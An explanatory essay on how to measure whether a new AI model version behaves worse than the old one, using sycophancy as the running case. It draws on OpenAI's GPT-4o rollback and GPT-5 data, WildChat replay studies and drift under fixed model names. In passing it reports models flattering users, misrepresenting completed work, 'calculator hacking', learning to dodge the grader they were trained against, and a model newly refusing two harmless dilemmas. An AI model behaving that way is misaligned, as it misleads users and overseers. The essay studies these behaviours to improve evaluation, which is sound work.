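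OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the user ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply.

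Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such a combination. For example, a ratings signal and a memory change might each alone raise the rate of flattery from 9% to 9.5%, but together raise it to 14%. OpenAI did test the combined update before release, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good. The A/B test covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

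OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It chose the users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so favourable ratings in the A/B test were to be expected. Users may well have liked the update, but the ratings were poor evidence that its replies were good for them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, a user who enjoys praise for his business plan may feel differently after spending his savings on it. Labelling the same test conversations for flattery could have exposed the problem without adding users to the test.

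OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours.

Withdrawing a version can provide useful evidence. If sycophancy rises when a version is released and falls when it is withdrawn, an unrelated event would have to have caused both changes. In this case, OpenAI had changed the prompt the night before the withdrawal, so a fall on Monday morning could have come from the new instructions. OpenAI was right not to wait for a cleaner experiment, but neither of its accounts gives a rate of sycophancy for any of these days.

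### OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5

OpenAI did measure sycophancy in A/B tests of its next major model. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, with the most recent GPT-4o. In a random sample of replies, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often for free users and 75% less often for paid users. That GPT-4o model was still in service, so the improvement isn't just the reversal of the April update.

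This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because an A/B test gives both models to real users over the same period. But OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives no sample sizes, margins of error or underlying rates. A fall of 69% could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, which many users would notice, or from 0.1% to 0.031%, which hardly anyone would.

The measurement could also exaggerate the fall. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and doesn't say whether it used the same grader in the A/B test. A model trained against a grader can learn to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader detects. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 6%, a 40% drop, but the grader detects 80% of the old model's flattery and only 40% of the new model's. With no false positives, the recorded rate would fall from 8% to 2.4%, a 70% drop.

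On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might elicit a bad reply, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, gpt-5-main 0.052 and the slower gpt-5-thinking 0.040 (lower is better). The card's text swaps the first two scores, but its table lists them as given here. The score fell by 64% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, close to the result from real traffic. This agreement is encouraging, but if the same grader scored both, both results would share its bias.

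The evidence is thinner for the October 3, 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve its replies to people in distress. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports that the update led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. Its system card addendum doesn't explain how it measured this or name the baseline, which was presumably the previous version.

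The addendum's tests do have a stated baseline, the August 15 version. Replies that broke OpenAI's policy fell by 90% on the mental health benchmark described earlier and by 95% on a new test for emotional reliance, both more than the reported fall of 65% to 80%. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours a newer model for the reasons given in the discussion of replay. On two existing tests about self-harm, unacceptable replies fell by a little under half.

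### When there is no random assignment

Developers sometimes move all users to a new model at once. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed all its older models from the ChatGPT interface, according to Surge AI, a company that evaluates models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that people deserve at least several months to switch models. A gradual change would also help with measurement, because some people would still be using the old version.

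One advantage of a sudden switch is that nobody chose the new version, so a difference between enthusiasts and everyone else can't produce the result. But the developer can compare only before with after, and has to allow for trends. Suppose flattery has been rising by 0.1 points a week because more people are asking for advice, and the new version has no effect. The average for the ten weeks after the release will still be 1 point higher than for the ten weeks before. The developer should fit a line to the earlier weeks, extend it past the release date and look for a jump from that line. Even a real jump may come from newcomers whom the launch attracted, so it helps to repeat the analysis with only people who used the product in both periods.

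In a staged rollout, some users keep the old version for a while. If the developer chooses the order at random, this is an A/B test until the last group switches. More often it goes plan by plan or country by country, and the groups differ from the start. The usual method is then difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the group that kept the old version from the change in the group that switched:

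effect = (switched, after − switched, before) − (kept, after − kept, before)

Suppose paid users get the new version on September 1 and free users keep the old one until October. The judge records these invented rates of flattery:

| | August | September | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid users (switched) | 8.0% | 11.0% | +3.0 |
| Free users (kept the old version) | 10.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 |
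| Difference | | | +1.5 |

Flattery also rose among free users, perhaps because students returned with personal statements to polish. If paid users would have had the same rise anyway, the new version accounts for 1.5 points of their 3-point rise. With 10,000 conversations from each group in each period, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the before-and-after change among paid users alone. The margin is wider because the change among free users has sampling error too.

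The calculation assumes that, without the release, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this, but the developer can check whether it is plausible by applying the formula to July and August, when both groups had the old version. The result should be close to zero. The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of percentage points or the same proportion of the starting rate. Free users' rate rose by 15% of its August level. If paid users' rate would also have risen by 15% without the release, it would have reached 9.2%, which makes the effect 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.5.

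Novelty can also distort the estimate. In the first days after a release, people ask the new version about itself, try to provoke it, or paste in old questions to compare the answers. The estimated effect might fall from 3 points in the first week to 1.5 by the third, so a developer should report it week by week and not stop the test after a few days. Other effects may grow, for example if the model stores more about a user over time and adapts to what they like to hear.

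If paid users can choose whether to switch, comparing switchers with non-switchers mixes the effect of the new model with differences between the people who choose each model. The developer can instead compare everyone who had the choice with everyone who didn't. Suppose the two groups differ by 0.6 points and a fifth of the paid users switched. If the offer had no effect on people who ignored it, the effect on the switchers was 0.6/0.2, or 3 points.

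Difference-in-differences can't separate changes that reach the same group at the same time. If paid users also get a longer memory on September 1, the 1.5 points are the combined effect of the new model and the longer memory. The simplest remedy is to release the two a few weeks apart, but the developer can instead give the longer memory to a random half of each group.

### Which part of the product changed?

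A/B tests have the same problem because they measure the effect of everything that differs between the groups. That may include the system prompt, filters, reasoning settings, memory and serving software as well as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Suppose a developer releases new weights and, having noticed some flattery in testing, a new system prompt that discourages it. Replaying the same messages with all four combinations might give these rates of flattery:

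| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 9% | 8% |
| New weights | 14% | 11% |

Users see a rise from 9% to 11%. The new weights add 5 percentage points with the old prompt and 3 with the new one. The new prompt removes 1 point from the old model and 3 from the new. A developer looking only at the overall rise would conclude that training had done little harm, but business customers who use the model through the API, without the new prompt, would get the full 5-point increase. OpenAI warns that system prompts are easy to change but influence replies less than further training does.

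The developer can test the effect of memory the same way, by replaying a message with and without the information the product has stored about the user. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A single overall rate could easily hide a problem that affects only users with a long chat history.

Reasoning settings are harder to hold fixed. When GPT-5 launched, a router decided whether the fast model or the reasoning model answered each message, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which replies people preferred and when they switched models. The mix of models called "GPT-5" could therefore change from week to week without a release, and the rate of flattery could change with it. The developer needs to log which model wrote each reply and how much it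 reasoned, as well as the requested setting.

### Drift under a fixed name

Serving software is probably the hardest part to check from usage records, because it can change while every recorded name and setting stays the same. The best example comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), by Haonan Huang of Princeton, who is not the Huang of *Values in the Wild*. Huang tests whether models' verdicts on moral dilemmas stay the same when the form of the question changes. A supplement compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June 2026 with its answers to matching questions in August, in 768 trials under the same model name.

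Anthropic documents that model name as a fixed snapshot and says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind it. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and Anthropic expects those changes to cause "minor differences".

Some of the differences were substantial. At the low reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before answering in 59% of trials in June and in none in August. With reasoning off, a measure of how much the printed order of the options swayed its answers roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. A measure of whether it contradicted itself when asked if it approved of an action and if it opposed the same action stayed at exactly −0.273. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary care.

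The change in reasoning is far too large to be due to chance. The estimate for printed order is less certain because it is based on 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. Huang sent the questions through a command-line program that added its own text, which changed only in its date and version stamps. The model could see those stamps, so they could have caused the change, though this is unlikely. Huang doesn't identify the mechanism and found no notice from Anthropic of a change.

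Not every model drifts like this. When Huang repeated identical questions to Haiku 4.5 after four weeks and to Sonnet 4.5 after two, the answers matched 97.5% and 98.8% of the time. The questions were also artificial dilemmas, not ordinary conversations. Still, a developer that had released another model between June and August could easily have blamed that release for the new refusals.

A change over time can also be mistaken for the effect of a prompt. Huang compared answers from Sonnet 4.6 collected through the command-line program, which adds its own instructions, with answers collected later without it. The effect of printed order differed by 0.057 between the two sets. On the same questions, it had shifted by 0.091 in that direction over time with the program in use throughout. Subtracting that shift leaves 0.034 in the opposite direction as the estimated effect of the instructions,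 and this was indistinguishable from zero.

Huang recommends repeating some of the same questions before combining data from different dates. A developer could send the old version a fixed set of messages every week, before and after a release, and subtract any drift in its responses from the new version's apparent effect. This works only if both versions run on the same serving software.

Drift also limits replay, because a version that a developer reruns months later may not behave as it did when people were using it. Setting Sonnet 4.6 to its maximum effort in August restored about 80% of the June volume of reasoning, but the model reasoned every time rather than 59% of the time, as in June, so the setting did not reproduce the June model's behaviour.

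### From a changed rate to a worse model

Suppose the recorded rate of flattery goes from 9% to 11% in the week of a release, and someone at the company writes that the new training data made the model worse. That sentence contains several claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded rate jumped at the release | Ordinary variation between weeks | Compare the jump with those in earlier weeks |
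| True flattery rose | The judge misreads the new style | Label replies from both versions by hand |
| The release caused the rise | Different users, or an event in the same week | Run an A/B test or keep a comparison group |
| The new weights caused it | A new prompt, filter, memory or serving change | Swap one part at a time |
| The new training data caused it | Other changes in the same training | Train a copy without the new data |
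| The model got worse | The change was worth having | Apply a standard stated in advance |

Published evidence usually doesn't establish how much training data contributed to a change in behaviour. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in replayed relationship conversations, which is reasonable evidence that the two models differ. But Anthropic notes that many things change between generations, and that without a counterfactual it can't make causal claims about how much the artificial relationship conversations in the training data contributed.

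The post's opening summary is less careful. It describes the improvement as having "generalized" from relationships to other kinds of guidance, which implies that the relationship data caused it. That may be true, since a model that learns to stand firm when discussing relationships may also stand firm when discussing investments. But we would also expect every kind of guidance to improve if some broader change to Opus 4.7's training had reduced sycophancy and the relationship data had little effect.

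To distinguish the two, Anthropic could train another copy of Opus 4.7 in the same way but without the relationship conversations. Suppose the old model flatters in 50% of replayed conversations, the new one in 25%, and the copy in 30%. The relationship conversations would then account for 5 of the 25 points. Training is partly random, so Anthropic should ideally train several copies with those conversations and several without. This is expensive for a large model, but the copies could share all but the last stage of training. The result would still apply only to that mixture of training methods, because changes can interact. In the GPT-4o update, changes that had looked harmless separately seem to have caused trouble together.

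OpenAI's explanation of that update is also unproven. Restoring the old version could show that something in the update was at fault, but not that it was the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI worded its explanation cautiously and published no experiment that removed only the signal.

### Worse by what standard?

An experiment can show that a model got worse only if someone has decided what the model should do. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's measure, but Surge AI describes a backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 "stiff and robotic". OpenAI and these people could both be describing the replies accurately and disagree only about which kind is better.

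In the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a user quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would have a warmer tone, with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start" that OpenAI says are "not flattery". The user complains that "Great question!" was appearing where it hadn't before. If a student asks what time zone Paris is in, a strict judge would count "Good question" as sycophantic because it is more praise than the question deserves. A judge that looked only for false claims about the merits of someone's work would probably let it pass. Without an agreed rule, the two judges could report opposite changes from the same update.

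A published specification gives people a standard to measure against. OpenAI's discourages sycophancy, so the company could call the April update a failure even though the users in its test had liked it. Other people may reject a developer's specification, but they can say whether they dispute the measurement or the goal. This is harder with a figure such as OpenAI's 65% to 80%, which counts replies that fall short of "desired behavior". Someone who thinks the model now sends people to a crisis line too readily can't tell from that figure how often this happens.

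A standard also has to deal with trade-offs. The October version of GPT-5 did far better than the August one on conversations about mental health, but slightly worse on a test of short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. A specification that lists both care and accuracy as goals doesn't settle whether that was an improvement unless it also indicates roughly how much accuracy the developer would give up for better care.

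## What outsiders can measure without a developer's logs

Most of the evidence on how versions differ in real use comes from the companies that built them. If OpenAI reports that a new model flatters free users 69% less often, nobody outside the company can label the same replies to check the figure. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that independent evaluators have to take such reports at face value.

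Privacy is a good reason for developers to keep the logs closed. The woman who asked how to refuse her brother a loan told a chatbot about his debts and his bakery without his consent. Even with his name deleted, anyone who knows the town could identify him. But companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes. Privacy justifies withholding the transcripts, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding a table of rates.

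### Two public collections

Outsiders can study some real conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave visitors free access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the release of their conversations and then confirm it. The first version of the dataset contains about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. The United States, Russia and China supplied the most, and 53% of the exchanges were in English.

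LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a free website where people could talk to one model or compare two. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, involved 25 models, and came from 210,479 IP addresses. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

Neither LMSYS users nor WildChat users resemble the general public. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues found near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, found a cluster of WildChat users who wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In a sample of WildChat's English conversations, 62% of opening messages asked for help with writing. Both collections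 probably contain few examples of how warmly a model treats recently divorced people.

WildChat is much better than the LMSYS dataset for comparing versions, because it records dated snapshots, three of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. Kireyev checked his WildChat samples and found that at least 99.7% of each came from a single snapshot. The LMSYS paper lists its OpenAI models only as "GPT-4" and "GPT-3.5-Turbo", although OpenAI updated its models halfway through the collection period. Nearly half of the LMSYS conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model, and only 7,304 are with GPT-4. The dataset also has no user identifiers, so researchers can't tell whether fifty similar conversations came from fifty people or one.

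Even with dated snapshots, changes in the mix of models and requests can distort comparisons between versions. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbots produced toxic messages at a higher rate than their users did. The chatbots' rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of June 27. They may be right, but they had also suspended their GPT-4 chatbot to save money, so it had no traffic from July to October. The mix of models therefore changed at almost the same time as the update. Comparing only the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 would remove the effect of that change, but not the effect of any change in what users asked.

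A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes newer models such as GPT-4o. Its daily traffic has enormous spikes, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, discards everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. The public version also leaves out conversations that a moderation tool flagged, which are the ones where models refuse most often. Anyone studying refusals has to apply for the full version.

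### OpenAI's test of WildChat replay

Researchers can also discard the old replies in WildChat and have current models answer the old messages. This applies the replay method OpenAI used on private conversations to public ones. It would be of limited use if WildChat's messages were too old or unusual to show how models behave today, and only a developer can check that.

In June 2026, OpenAI published *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A judge labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared how often each kind occurred with its rate in real ChatGPT conversations, using about 200,000 or more per model.

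For the three newest models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about 3 on average, according to the post. Williams and colleagues report a mean error of a factor of 2.44 for the same models, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI replayed recent private conversations. If the true rate were 30 per 100,000 replies, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 12 or 73. Across all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11.

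Sheahan and Carroll call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair for separating common from rare misbehaviour, since the rates span four orders of magnitude. The predictions are less helpful for tracking changes between versions, where OpenAI counts a change by a factor of 1.5 as large.

Ranking models within one category is a better test. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models in each of 18 categories, once by WildChat rate and once by production rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Swapping first and third place in a correct ranking of five models would give 0.6, so the WildChat rankings were typically about that far wrong. Williams and colleagues found that comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time.

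### Why old prompts rank better than they measure

A rate depends on the mix of requests as well as the model. In the earlier example, the old version flattered users in 25% of advice conversations and 8% of others, and the new version did so in 20% and 7%. If advice makes up 5% of an old public dataset and 25% of current traffic, the overall rate rises from about 9% for the old version in the dataset to about 10% for the new version in current traffic, even though the new version flatters users less often in both categories.

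| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery on the public dataset | 8.85% | 7.65% |
| Flattery in current traffic | 12.25% | 10.25% |

Both rates measured on the public dataset are too low, but they rank the versions correctly because the new version is better at both kinds of request. If a new version is better at one kind of request and worse at another, the ranking can depend on the mix of requests (see the discussion of standardisation). Old prompts therefore rank versions reliably only when one version is better on most kinds of request or when the mix has not changed much.

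Public chat datasets can't show how a model behaves in situations they don't contain. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Few resemble agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. In the six categories most closely related to such work, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. The typical error in these categories must be smaller than that, because they supplied nearly a third of the estimates and only 5% of all estimates were off by more than a factor of 11. A few very large errors presumably raised the average. Still, WildChat is a poor guide to agentic behaviour.

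Replaying WildChat messages through a newer model can reveal behaviours that didn't exist when people wrote the messages. For example, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replay at a rate similar to its rate in deployment.

### What outsiders can't repeat

An outside researcher can download WildChat and rerun the replay, but cannot repeat the comparison with private data needed to judge how far to trust it. The researcher also lacks the full set of production safety systems that OpenAI included in its replay, and the private model reasoning that OpenAI's judge could read. Hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error from 3.6 to 4.0 across the misalignment categories, and roughly tripled it for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll did not test the effect of removing the safety systems.

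The validation also covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat came from people using earlier OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may predict other companies' models less well. None of the 19 categories measures refusals, warmth or sycophancy, so an outsider who replays WildChat to compare sycophancy is assuming the method works for that too.

Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations, the two methods ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way. The agreement is striking, but the models spanned a period of general improvement, which makes them easier to rank than two neighbouring versions. Sheahan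 and Carroll also worried that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, might favour other OpenAI models. They repeated the test with o3 as judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

### Fixed questions and dated snapshots

The cheapest method for outsiders is to write a set of questions, send them to both versions of a model through the developer's API and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

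"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reports a test of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a new set of 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, with the replies labelled by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, and its refusals shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a sentence of apology. GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%, but a difference of only six questions is much weaker evidence of a change.

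Chen and colleagues also put 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March and 22.1% in June, when it often replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times, but 27% of its answers changed. To find out how much of this was chance, they ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of questions and the two June runs on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%. Kaplan calls these repeat runs the closest published counterpart of his null test, though he adds that Chen and colleagues don't report how small a change they could have detected.

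Both snapshots received the same questions, so a shift in users or tasks can't explain the results. The drop from 97.6% to 22.1% shows that GPT-4 had changed a great deal. It doesn't show how often users noticed, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot to choose an option from an opinion poll.

### One model name, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues studied longer and more realistic conversations. They used 14 opening messages, such as one from a person who has slept for two hours, feels "aligned" with the lifts in the building and wants a plan for the day. The language model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns. Graders scored the strength of four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including pushback and suggestions to seek help.

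In early October 2025, the researchers tested the model that OpenAI's API offered as "gpt-5-chat-latest" on 14 openings and compared the results with a run on the same openings in mid-August, soon after GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 graded both sets of results. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but the balance had reversed by October, with a margin of the same order of magnitude.

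Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and no run was repeated on the same date. But a reversal this large is unlikely to be chance, and GPT-4o, tested alongside this model, scored about the same both times. If the simulated user or the grading had changed, GPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too.

OpenAI's documentation says that "gpt-5-chat-latest" points to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so the model probably changed while the name stayed the same. The October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model is a likely cause of the reversal, although Kirgis and colleagues don't identify one. If that update was the cause, they independently detected the improvement that OpenAI reported on its own mental health benchmark.

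Tests of a model name go out of date quickly when the developer keeps changing the model behind it, but tests of dated snapshots, like those of Chen and colleagues, remain valid for those snapshots while the developer keeps them unchanged. Kirgis and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that such changes make the testing of models "practically for naught".

### The API is not the product

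A harder problem is that the API may not reproduce what people see in the app. To test this, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand and pasted the replies back. The table shows average scores per turn from two human graders. Strong instances of a behaviour count for more, and one reply can contain several.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour, API | 12.70 | 1.95 | −85% |
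| Harmful behaviour, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.26 | −69% |
| Sycophancy, API | 1.98 | 0.77 | −61% |
| Sycophancy, ChatGPT | 1.66 | 0.78 | −53% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and through the API, but testing through the API made the improvement look larger than it was in ChatGPT, mainly because GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. The app's system prompt, filters or routing could account for this difference, but an outsider can't tell which.

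Kirgis and colleagues found that sycophancy fell in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's own A/B tests also showed a fall. The sizes of the two falls aren't comparable, because OpenAI sampled ordinary traffic and Kirgis and colleagues simulated people losing touch with reality. Their human graders' scores for sycophancy also agreed poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21.

Testing the app by hand is slow and incomplete. The researchers used temporary chats, which prevented one conversation from influencing the next but also excluded any effect of memory. They did not calibrate the simulated user against real conversations. Even a carefully written set of questions doesn't show how often real people ask similar ones.

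### Donations, access and published figures

Donated conversations could answer that question. WildChat in effect collects donations in exchange for free access, but it attracts people who want a free chatbot and don't mind strangers reading what they type. To compare versions, researchers would do better to recruit ordinary users of a product and ask them to donate their conversations from before and after a release. By the earlier formulas, detecting a rise in flattery from 9% to 11% would take about 1,300 people, each donating five conversations per version, assuming a perfect judge and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's conversations. Donors would probably still hold back their most private conversations, and they can't consent on behalf of other people they mention.

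Researchers can also work with logs that stay closed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analyses conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that can't be released, and repeats the analysis on WildChat so that others can check at least that part. Anthropic's pilot lets outside teams choose questions, which Anthropic then answers in aggregate using its own tools. This protects users well, but Anthropic still controls the sample, the judge and the release of the results. It was probably right to withhold one set of the Oxford team's results, but outsiders couldn't check that decision.

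Published aggregates require the least trust from users, and detailed ones let readers redo the calculations and dispute the conclusions. Williams and colleagues published their rates by category and version, registered their forecasts and disclosed their mistakes. One mistake was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made replay look better than it was. Readers still can't tell from these figures whether the judge labelled the conversations correctly.

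### What a developer would have to publish

For others to check a claim that a new version flatters people less, the developer would need to publish most of the following:

| Published information | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot names, and dates of changes to prompts, filters and routing | See whether something other than the model changed |
| Sampling dates, exclusions, and numbers of users and conversations | Judge who is missing and how precise the rates are |
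| Counts of flattery by type of request and language, for each version | Recalculate the change for any mix of requests |
| The judge's model and instructions, and its error rates on each version | Correct the rates and try the judge on other text |
| The result of comparing a version with itself | See how much change to expect from noise |
| Both versions' replies to a public set of prompts, with labels | Relabel the replies and repeat the test |
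| An analysis plan registered in advance | Detect selective reporting |

To protect users, the developer would also have to merge small groups before publishing the counts.

The public set of prompts would be especially useful if the developer also published each version's rate in real traffic, as OpenAI did for its 19 categories. Outsiders could rerun the public prompts and check whether they get the same figures as the developer. Matching figures would be good evidence that the developer's judge and models work as described, though outsiders would still have to trust the developer's figures for real traffic. An independent auditor could check those by drawing a random sample of conversations on the developer's own systems, relabelling them without knowing which version wrote each reply, and publishing only the counts.
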